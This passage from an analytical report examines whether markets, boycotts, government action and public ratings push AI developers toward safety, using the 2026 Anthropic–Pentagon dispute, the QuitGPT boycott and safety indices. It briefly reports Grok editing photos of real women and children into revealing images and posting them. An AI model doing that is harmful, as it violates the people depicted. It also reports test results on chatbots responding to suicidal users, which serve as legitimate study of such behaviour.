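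Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported. Lin's early injunction had prevented much of the damage, so the listing does not show that the full set of measures would have been harmless. The government also found Claude hard to give up, which made it easier for Anthropic to refuse than it would have been for a developer with a less capable model. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

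### Would every developer drop its limits?

The dispute seems to imply that any developer in Anthropic's position would gain by dropping its limits. A simple game shows when that is true. Suppose two developers compete for military work worth $200 million. Each values keeping its limits at $30 million, because it would lose staff, goodwill and some self-respect by dropping them. The buyer prefers a developer without limits but will accept limits if both developers insist on them. If both offer the same terms, they share the work equally. The table gives one developer's payoff in millions of dollars.

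| | Its rival keeps limits | Its rival drops limits |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps limits | 130 | 30 |
| It drops limits | 200 | 100 |

Each developer does better by dropping its limits, whatever the other does, but if both drop them, each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to release early that Choi and colleagues describe.

If each developer values its limits at more than $100 million, however, both keep them. At $120 million, for example, a developer that keeps its limits gets a total value of $220 million instead of $200 million if its rival does the same, and $120 million instead of $100 million if its rival drops its limits. Anthropic's refusal suggests that it valued its two limits highly.

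Hegseth's threat adds a penalty for a developer that refuses alone. Suppose the penalty is $1 billion, and the Pentagon would not impose it on both developers because it would then have nobody to buy from. A developer that values its limits at $120 million will still keep them if its rival does. But if its rival gives in, holding out alone loses it $880 million, so it gives in too. Each developer's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes Hegseth's remark about his "many other vendors" an effective threat even if those vendors would have preferred to keep their own limits. This may also explain why employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity, against their employers' commercial interest.

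OpenAI's agreement only partly fits the game. OpenAI took on the military work just as Anthropic was losing it, and it accepted use for all lawful purposes. But it said it had kept limits against using its models to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or automatically make high-stakes decisions about people. It would also run the models on its own cloud service, with its own safeguards and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions in protest, and within days OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies.

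OpenAI's limits give the government more say than Anthropic's did. OpenAI's published ban on directing autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so this limit is weaker than a flat ban. The added wording on surveillance is closer to what Anthropic wanted, but a ban on deliberate surveillance may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was not a neutral judge because his company had just lost the work.

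The game therefore needs a third option, in which a developer keeps its limits in a form the buyer can accept. If this wins the whole contract and preserves even $10 million of the $30 million that the limits are worth, the developer gets $210 million, compared with $200 million if it drops them. With this option, competition weakens the limits without removing them. The first refusal may have helped OpenAI, because a buyer that has just lost one supplier has a reason to settle quickly with the next.

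It is still unclear why the Pentagon accepted any limits from OpenAI after treating two from Anthropic as intolerable. The difference in wording may explain it, since OpenAI left more of the disputed cases to the government. But if Lin is right, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic's public criticism more than its contract terms, and a developer could have kept similar limits by negotiating quietly. That would make such limits somewhat easier to keep, but it would also discourage developers from speaking openly about risks, which others rely on them to do.

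### When governments remove an unsafe product

Governments can also exclude a developer as regulators, to protect people who never bought its product. Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or with most of their clothes removed. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly.

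Neither government needed access to xAI's internal tests, because anyone could look at the images. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices asking for better safeguards and thought the replies relied too much on users to report abuse. Without outside pressure, xAI had little commercial reason to stop, because the women in the photographs could not punish it as customers and some of its customers wanted the images.

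Its first response, the day before Indonesia's block, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February after X promised further safeguards. Britain, the European Union and California were also investigating, so the changes can't be attributed to the two blocks alone.

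The blocks caused ordinary users little inconvenience, since they could turn to ChatGPT, Gemini or many other chatbots. This made it easier for the two governments to act, and it made the blocks more of a threat to xAI, whose users might not come back. But a block could not stop someone in another country from using Grok on photographs of Malaysian women, which xAI could prevent only by changing Grok itself.

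In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for about 18 days. The order applied to particular models rather than the whole company, so customers could go back to an older version of Claude or use a rival's model. Customers who had built products around Fable 5 had more trouble, because they had to test a replacement at short notice and then decide less than three weeks later whether to switch back. Eighteen days is probably too short to train a new leading model from scratch, so any changes Anthropic made in that time more likely concerned its safeguards, who could use the models, or what it told the government.

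Regulators who judge advanced models may have to use confidential tests or secret intelligence. These can help them find dangers that no customer could see, but also make it hard for outsiders to tell a justified order from a mistaken or political one. The Pentagon case gives some reason to worry about this. After six months of litigation, Lin found that the government's entire rationale for the measures before her was Michael's four-page memo.

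It was also clearer in the Grok case what the developer had to do. xAI could regain access by fixing a specific fault, and the regulators could check the fix by trying the same requests again. Anthropic had no such test to pass. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid punishment by accepting his terms, and Michael was still complaining about Anthropic's terms in November. But the government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and she concluded that giving in on 27 February would not have been enough. Developers have little reason to change their conduct if they would be penalized anyway.

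Two days after Indonesia blocked Grok for having too few safeguards, Hegseth announced that it would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

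## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT and what paying customers respond to

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for having too many limits. OpenAI announced a military agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic lost its government work, and some OpenAI customers left because they thought the company had accepted too few limits. Many of them moved to Claude. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe the same split between buyers, with the dispute making contractors cautious about Claude while public use surged.

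The boycott, called QuitGPT, began in January as a grassroots campaign, and the agreement made it far more popular. It is probably the largest test so far of whether consumers will leave an AI developer because of its conduct.

### The first four days

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on app use. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent between Friday 27 February and Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, and on Monday 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

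| Change from the day before, United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | up 14% | up 37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | down 13% | up 51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | down 13% | up 5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | down 5% | up 8% |

Part of ChatGPT's fall was probably due to lower weekend use, since many people use it for work. Lee puts its US daily users only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. Website visits fell by 17 per cent, but Lee seems to compare a Sunday with a Monday, which would exaggerate the fall. Claude gained users over the same weekend, so its growth is harder to attribute to the weekend.

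The evidence that new customers avoided ChatGPT is weaker. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites another data company, Similarweb, which estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by nearly 4 per cent on 1 March, to about 312,000. Sensor Tower estimated that downloads in the United States fell by 5 per cent that day. Similarweb also estimated that Claude's downloads rose from about 110,000 to 186,000 in one day.

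Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store on 28 February, up from 124th a month earlier. But it had already climbed to within about 30 places of the top by 22 February, before the Pentagon dispute became a crisis. Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month.

### How large the boycott was

The effect of a 295 per cent rise in uninstalls depends on how many people uninstall the app on an ordinary day, and Lee gives no count. If 1 user in 2,000 does, about 4 in 2,000 would have done so on the Saturday. Lee also estimates that average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were three times as high as in the previous 30 days. On the same assumption, 12 users in 2,000 would have removed the app over those four days instead of the usual 4, an extra loss of 0.4 per cent of users.

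Some of these people kept using ChatGPT. They could still open it in a browser or reinstall the app later, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's. On 2 March, at the height of the boycott, ChatGPT's worldwide daily users grew by 3 per cent and Claude's by 10 per cent, so ChatGPT gained about 18 daily users for every one that Claude gained. Some of this growth would have been people returning to work on a Monday, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a mass departure.

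The organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto's commentary on the campaign, describes them as signatures. Someone can sign without cancelling a subscription or ever having used ChatGPT, and others may have left without signing. The number is a poor measure of lost customers, but it can give a rough idea of what the campaign might have cost OpenAI.

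ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, according to Alberto, and KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) puts OpenAI's paying subscribers at about 50 million, so about one user in 18 paid. The table assumes that all 2.5 million signatories left, that those who paid were paying $20 a month, and that OpenAI was aiming for about $30 billion in revenue in 2026.

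| Share of signatories who had been paying | Subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125,000 | $30 million | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.25 million | $300 million | 1% |
| 100% | 2.5 million | $600 million | 2% |

The true figure is probably nearer the top row than the bottom one. Even in Alberto's deliberately drastic scenario, in which 10 million people leave, 5 per cent of them paying customers, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of its target.

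Alberto also compares the boycott with a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. They had groups of 20 people agree on a convention and then introduced a minority who pushed for a different one. The minority succeeded only once it made up a quarter of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. But a convention is useful only if other people follow it, which isn't true of a chatbot, and OpenAI would suffer long before it lost a quarter of its users.

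The boycott may have mattered more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's mobile audience had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and another 25 per cent on the Saturday. So a boycott that barely hurts a large developer can still substantially reward a small one that behaves differently. The reward was limited here because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumers provide only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, compared with about 60 per cent of OpenAI's at the start of 2026.

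### The months that followed

ChatGPT had been losing market share for a year before the boycott took off. According to Alberto, its share of US mobile use of AI apps fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026. Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent over the same period, and Grok's from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. Grok gained the most, despite the weak safeguards that led Indonesia and Malaysia to block it. So most of this shift doesn't seem to have come from customers seeking stronger safeguards. ChatGPT also didn't necessarily lose users, since the whole market was growing.

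ChatGPT also kept growing in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people in every age group sent more messages. It gives no totals, and only the last month of the quarter came after the military agreement, so the quarterly average could hide a temporary loss in March.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June, three months after the boycott. ChatGPT was still far ahead, as the main assistant for 58 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent for Gemini and 7 per cent for Claude. There is no matching survey from before the boycott, so we can't tell from these results how many people switched.

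Zou also asked people which assistants they trusted most. Among respondents who had ranked both, 59 per cent placed Claude above ChatGPT. Only 41 per cent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it put it among their top three, compared with 76 per cent of its users. ChatGPT did better among its own non-users, at 54 per cent. Some of the people persuaded by the publicity in February would have become Claude users by June, so the lower figure among non-users doesn't show that the publicity failed to persuade people who had never tried Claude.

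The best evidence on subscribers who knew both products comes from email receipts. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* covers about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5 per cent of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude. About two-thirds of this second group kept both subscriptions, 24.7 per cent kept only Claude, and 5 per cent kept only ChatGPT.

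Claude was clearly winning among people who had already paid for both services. But they had started paying for Claude before the dispute with the Pentagon, and YipitData does not show which month they cancelled ChatGPT. Some may have cancelled in protest, and others because they preferred Claude for coding. Among the much larger group who paid only for ChatGPT, fewer than a fifth appear to have left for any reason in six months, which limits how many could have left because of the boycott. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations, so the true share could be higher.

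### What makes subscribers switch

Egan and colleagues studied US credit and debit card payments from January 2021 to April 2026, using records that cover 174 million people. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* explains that their main analysis covers 82 million, because they counted only months in which a person made at least 20 payments. This made it more likely that they were seeing the person's main card. Fiserv, a payments company, supplied the records and pays one of the researchers as a consultant. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

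In April 2026 about 2.9 per cent of the consumers in this sample paid for an AI service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI; 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic. Nearly all customers paid $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, 20 to 45 per cent of customers were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions.

A PNC Bank report is only weak evidence against this. It concludes that subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, but seven months isn't very long. If customers cancelled at a steady rate and stayed for seven months on average, only about 16 per cent would remain after a year. The true share is probably higher, since many subscribers in a fast-growing market joined too recently to have stayed longer.

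YipitData's figures imply that people leave more slowly. If 80.4 per cent stay for six months, and the same share of those stay for another six, about 65 per cent remain after a year. But YipitData may miss some cancellations, and it tracked everyone subscribed on one day, including long-standing customers, who are less likely to leave.

Either way, ordinary cancellations are large compared with the boycott. A provider that keeps 45 per cent of its customers for a year loses more than 6 per cent a month, assuming a steady rate. For OpenAI's 50 million subscribers, that would be about 3 million cancellations a month, or about 1.8 million at YipitData's slower rate. Applying American rates to customers worldwide is crude, but OpenAI probably loses more subscribers in two ordinary months than the boycott could have taken even if every signatory had been a paying customer.

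This makes it hard for a developer to learn from customers who leave quietly. Its accounts don't distinguish someone who cancels in disgust at the developer's security from someone who has finished a university course. Ferejohn's incumbent, by contrast, knows which standard she has to meet. A public campaign such as QuitGPT shows the developer what its departing customers object to, even if it adds little to the number who leave.

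Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases, and payments to Anthropic grew rapidly after one. Card records can't show why any one person switched, but the timing suggests that many people are looking for a more capable model. Some may be adding a service instead of replacing one. The University of Maryland's *Cybersecurity Budgeting* page summarises a study of app-store data for seven assistants up to December 2025, which found that major launches coincided with growth in the whole market and took few users from rivals. But app downloads are mostly free, so people who add one assistant have less reason to drop another than paying subscribers do.

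Egan and colleagues also estimated a model of demand to study loyalty. A person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may find them more useful together, or may be keen on AI in general. The researchers separated these explanations by following the same people over time. They found that people differ much more in how much they value AI in general than in which provider they prefer. People who already have one service also get less out of a second than they used to, because the services have become more alike.

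These findings are mixed for a developer that spends more on safety. Customers with little loyalty can easily leave a careless rival, so S, the switching cost in the inequality for when a buyer switches, is low. But these customers are also very sensitive to price, so the developer may lose them if it charges more to pay for its precautions. Egan and colleagues thought that a provider could gain lasting market power if its model became so much better that rivals could not match it. That power would make it easier for a developer to pay for precautions, but also easier to neglect them without losing customers.

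### Customers who use several assistants

Estimates of how many people use more than one assistant depend on what counts as use. In Zou's survey, four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43 per cent regularly gave different tasks to different ones. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82.4 per cent of respondents used at least two, but they recruited mainly through technology forums, where keen users are common, and only 170 people answered this question completely. Egan and colleagues found that having several subscriptions was common among paying users but had become less so as each service gained capabilities.

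Customers who already have a second assistant can leave the first without learning a new product, which makes their threat to leave more credible. But they can also move only the tasks that matter and keep the first subscription, as did most people in YipitData's sample who paid for both. The first developer still receives its $20 a month and may not realise that it has lost anything.

People also have different reasons for choosing each assistant. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, respondents chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, DeepSeek because others recommended it, and Grok for its content policy. Their most common complaints were false answers and content filters. Making a model more accurate gives most customers what they want, but making it refuse more requests may annoy people who had no harmful purpose. They can then switch to an assistant with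 fewer filters, whose developer has little reason to turn them away.

### Companies as customers

Companies have also moved towards Anthropic, but mostly before the dispute. Digiday cites data from Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. By March 2026, 56 per cent of the organisations in Ramp's data that paid for generative AI used Anthropic, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. The dispute became a crisis only in late February, so it can't explain much of that rise. The data cover only Ramp's own customers, who may be quicker to adopt new software than the average company. A company that buys from both Anthropic and OpenAI is counted as a customer of each, so the figures don't show how many companies left OpenAI.

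A mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, cited by Awan and colleagues, found that Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI among businesses and that most organisations used several models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result. Alberto gives a later estimate that 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models went to Anthropic and 27 per cent to OpenAI. In coding the gap was wider, at 54 per cent to 21 per cent. This fits Kahn's finding that companies chose Claude mainly for its performance.

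None of these sources covers whether companies changed supplier because of the Pentagon dispute. The business customers who contacted Anthropic in alarm did so because of how the government's measures might affect them. A consumer could support Anthropic's refusal for $20 a month, but a company that did the same might have put its own government contracts at risk.

### What people would pay for a safer assistant

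Zou tested what people would pay for privacy by asking each respondent to make six choices, each between two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The price and the treatment of customers varied at random. For example, one plan might cost less but let staff read the customer's conversations, while the other cost more and did not. The value of a feature is the price difference at which people would be equally likely to choose a plan with it or a plan without it.

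| Feature | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No use of conversations for training | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These are large sums compared with a typical $20 subscription. But the choices were hypothetical, and people in surveys often overstate what they would do for a good cause, as the experiments on corrupt politicians showed. Over 80 per cent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, yet only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. (Zou works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in how people use AI assistants.)

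Zou attributes the gap to ignorance. About 60 per cent of respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Knowing was associated with using 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting chat history, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. But the most concerned respondents would then use about 0.67 more tools than the least concerned, so concern may matter more than Zou suggests. It may also lead people to find out about the policy.

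*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. On average they bid about as much as the protection was worth to them, and people who liked personalised AI bid more than theory predicted. Its real economic stakes make the experiment stronger evidence than a survey. But few real labels could remove all doubt as this one did, because a developer can promise good security or pay for an audit but can't honestly guarantee that it will never have a leak.

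Both experiments concern harm to the buyer. There seems to be no published experiment on what people would pay for an assistant that is less likely to help a stranger plan a cyberattack, or whose developer takes more care not to lose control of its models. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a choice experiment with about 5,000 planned participants, but the features they list are provider type, performance, access and price.

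Such an experiment could use Zou's method. It might compare a plan from a developer that had passed an independent security audit with a plan from one that had refused an audit. The researchers could also tell some participants that the audit covered theft of their own conversations and others that it covered misuse of the model against strangers. The difference between the two prices would give an estimate of w, the share of the harm that buyers act as if they bear themselves. A test with real subscriptions would still be better, since people can say they would pay to protect strangers without having to pay.

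Privacy and safety can also conflict. Zou's respondents would pay most to stop people from reading their conversations, but a developer may need staff to read some of them to investigate suspected misuse. A developer that offered complete privacy would lose one way of catching someone planning an attack. Automated monitoring reduces this conflict, although a person usually has to check the serious cases.

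### A difference that anyone could see

QuitGPT does show that some customers will act because of harm to other people. Few of those who left ChatGPT could have expected the Pentagon to put them under surveillance or attack them with an autonomous weapon, so they behaved as if w were well above zero. Leaving was also easy, because Claude had a free version, was about as capable, and had recently added a way to import what another assistant had stored about a user. Customers gave up so little by switching that even a modest concern for others was enough to make them do it.

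The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of the campaign, said that successful boycotts are "narrow and easy", with a clear target and good alternatives. QuitGPT had both after 27 February because one company had refused the Pentagon's terms and another had signed an agreement. People could choose between them without understanding AI. Wide news coverage also let people know that many others were leaving at the same time, much as local radio may have done for voters in Brazil.

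But customers were responding to a much larger difference between Anthropic and OpenAI than the real one, which was in the wording of their contracts. Lee describes Claude as having refused to partner with the Department of War, but Anthropic had objected to only two military uses, and OpenAI said it had limits on both too.

They also seem to have overlooked a point against Anthropic, which had withdrawn its promise to pause four days before the surge in uninstalls. Digiday observed that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". A customer who moved to Claude that weekend because it was safer may still have made the right choice, but the limits on military use were poor evidence of how well either company tested its models or protected them from theft.

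Opinion of OpenAI also changed more than opinion of Anthropic. Digiday reports scores out of 100 from Pulsar, a company that tracks how people talk about brands. OpenAI's score fell from 55.5 before the agreement to 49.3 after it, while Anthropic's rose from 61.2 to 63.9. In the terms used for elections, this looks more like sanctioning OpenAI than selecting Anthropic.

The boycott may have been one reason OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days, though its own staff and other critics were objecting too. It helped that customers were complaining about something OpenAI could change quickly and publicly. If they had demanded better protection against hackers, OpenAI could have announced an improvement just as quickly, but customers would have had no way to check that it had made one.

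## Public ratings of AI developers' safety

Customers can rarely check for themselves whether a developer has improved its security or tested a model properly. A public rating could give them some of this information, as hygiene grades do for people choosing a restaurant. It would raise r in the inequality for when a buyer switches, where r is the share of the difference between developers that the buyer can detect. Two ratings cover most of the leading AI developers, one of their safety practices and one of how much they disclose.

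### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very advanced AI), governance, and information sharing. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and public safety tests. They also sent each developer a survey about matters companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protections.

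Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the developers grades from A+ to F. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No developer scored above a D+ in existential safety.

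The top three developers' scores had hardly changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, but this lowered its scorecard grade from C+ to C. If four experts graded each area, one could have caused the whole drop by giving OpenAI a C instead of a B- in a single area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

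Other changes were too large to dismiss this way. Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI lost 0.52 points and fell from fourth to seventh, with lower grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not answer the survey.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the first edition published after the company withdrew its promise to pause. The experts noticed the withdrawal, and one thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But they gave Anthropic credit for its detailed risk thresholds and for the outside reviews it had promised. A customer who had chosen Anthropic for its promise to pause could not have learned of the withdrawal from the grade.

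The overall score can also hide details that matter to a particular buyer. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same grades for risk assessment and existential safety, so Anthropic's lead comes from the other four areas. A buyer who worries mainly about a developer losing control of a model would find almost no difference between the two. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that companies may present their products as safer than others when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

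The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what developers report and has to assume it is true. It does not compare how well developers protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it. A developer could therefore neglect this protection without losing points.

### Points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, also called general-purpose AI models. A developer could earn one point for disclosing each of 100 kinds of information. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern how people use it and how the developer responds to problems.

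A developer earns each point by publishing information, whatever it reveals. A developer that openly described weak safeguards would score higher than one that kept strong safeguards secret. Many points also have little to do with safety, such as those for disclosing how much water training used or how the developer organises its staff.

Seven developers submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The developers could then correct mistakes or publish more, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

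IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. But the researchers had replaced or changed 91 of the 100 items, often to make them stricter, and had added several companies. The fall therefore exaggerates how much less developers disclose. Some did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used to train its main model.

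Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may have scored higher because business customers ask more questions, although the researchers thought the scores mostly reflected how much each company cared about transparency.

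### How far the ratings agree

Eight developers appear in both ratings. The table ranks them only against one another.

| Developer | Safety grade and score, summer 2026 | Change since winter 2025 | Place for safety practice | Place for disclosure | Change in disclosure score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | −0.03 | 2 | 3 | −14 |
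| Google | C (2.01) | −0.07 | 3 | 2 | −6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | 4 | 5 | −29 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | 5 | 6 | New |
| xAI | F (0.65) | −0.52 | 6 | 8 | New |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | −0.55 | 7 | 4 | New |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | New | 8 | 7 | −37 |

The two ratings rank developers in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). DeepSeek's position differs most. It lets anyone download its models, and developers that do so tend to disclose more, but it has no published safety framework. Meta rose in one rating and lost about half its points in the other, but the two changes cover different periods.

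The two ratings' agreement is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because both depend largely on what developers publish. Information sharing is one of the Safety Index's six areas, and if a developer publishes little, the experts have little to credit in the other five. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The ratings show that the leading developers document their precautions much better than the rest. The leaders probably also take more precautions, but the ratings can't show how many more.

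### When silence reveals the worst developer

In theory, a careful developer should not need a rating. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove their quality will do so even if no law requires it. Suppose the safety practices of four developers are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to buyers, who know these values but not which developer is which. If no developer discloses anything, buyers will pay each the average, 2.5.

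The best developer gains by proving that it is worth 4. Buyers then know that the other three are worth 2 on average, so the developer worth 3 gains by proving its quality too. The remaining two now average 1.5, so the developer worth 2 has reason to do the same. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that it is worth 1.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for transparency reports and received seven, half as many as in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. One company said its team was too busy. Another thought such transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies do so. Anthropic did not submit a report either, yet it disclosed more than the other seven developers in the table, so the missing report was a poor guide to its quality.

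The Safety Index fits the theory better, since the four developers that did not answer its survey took the last four places. But answering the survey earns credit, and a missing answer leaves the experts with less evidence, so part of this pattern comes from the scoring.

Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that proof is free. If proof cost 1.2, the developer worth 4 would still disclose and be left with 2.8. The developer worth 3 would be left with 1.8, less than the 2 it could get by staying silent with the other two, so all three would stay silent. An AI developer that wants to prove it is careful has to give outsiders access to its models and staff, which takes time and may expose trade secrets or weaknesses that hackers could use.

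Most of what developers publish about safety is claims without proof. The Safety Index's experts found that almost no developer had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Outside testers examined some models, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered them payment, which limits their independence. If nobody checks the claims, a careless developer can publish the same ones as a careful developer.

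Buyers also have to notice when a developer is silent. If they assume that any silent developer is average, the developer worth 2 does better by saying nothing, because buyers will value it at 2.5. Most people in Zou's survey did not even know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so probably few customers would notice that a developer had left its test results out of a report.

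The argument also works only if buyers agree on what is better. The Safety Index's experts criticised some of Anthropic's military work, while the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on that work. The index gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Some buyers would see that as a political position rather than a safety practice. When buyers disagree, a developer may keep quiet to avoid offending some of them, so its silence does not mean that it is the worst.

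### Testing the products

A customer uses a particular product, which may not behave as the developer's rating suggests. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies responded to a person with suicidal thoughts. They ran 150 scripted conversations with each chatbot in September 2026.

Each conversation began with a simulated user expressing suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted friend, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, and the researchers recorded whether the chatbot recommended help again. They used one language model to identify whether each reply recommended outside help and another to classify the rest of the reply.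 The second model's judgements about a sample of 100 replies matched a human researcher's 91 per cent of the time.

The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7 per cent of conversations. Since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services, which may be one reason they responded so similarly. They differed widely once the user declined. The number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives results for eight of the chatbots.

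| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
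| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 4.0% | 50.3% | 4.7% |
| ChatGPT default model (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Of the eight developers in both company ratings, Anthropic came first each time, but its four models were the quickest of the 17 chatbots to stop recommending outside help. xAI, which did badly in both ratings, had the second most persistent chatbot. A customer who used the company ratings to choose a chatbot that would keep recommending outside help could have been badly misled.

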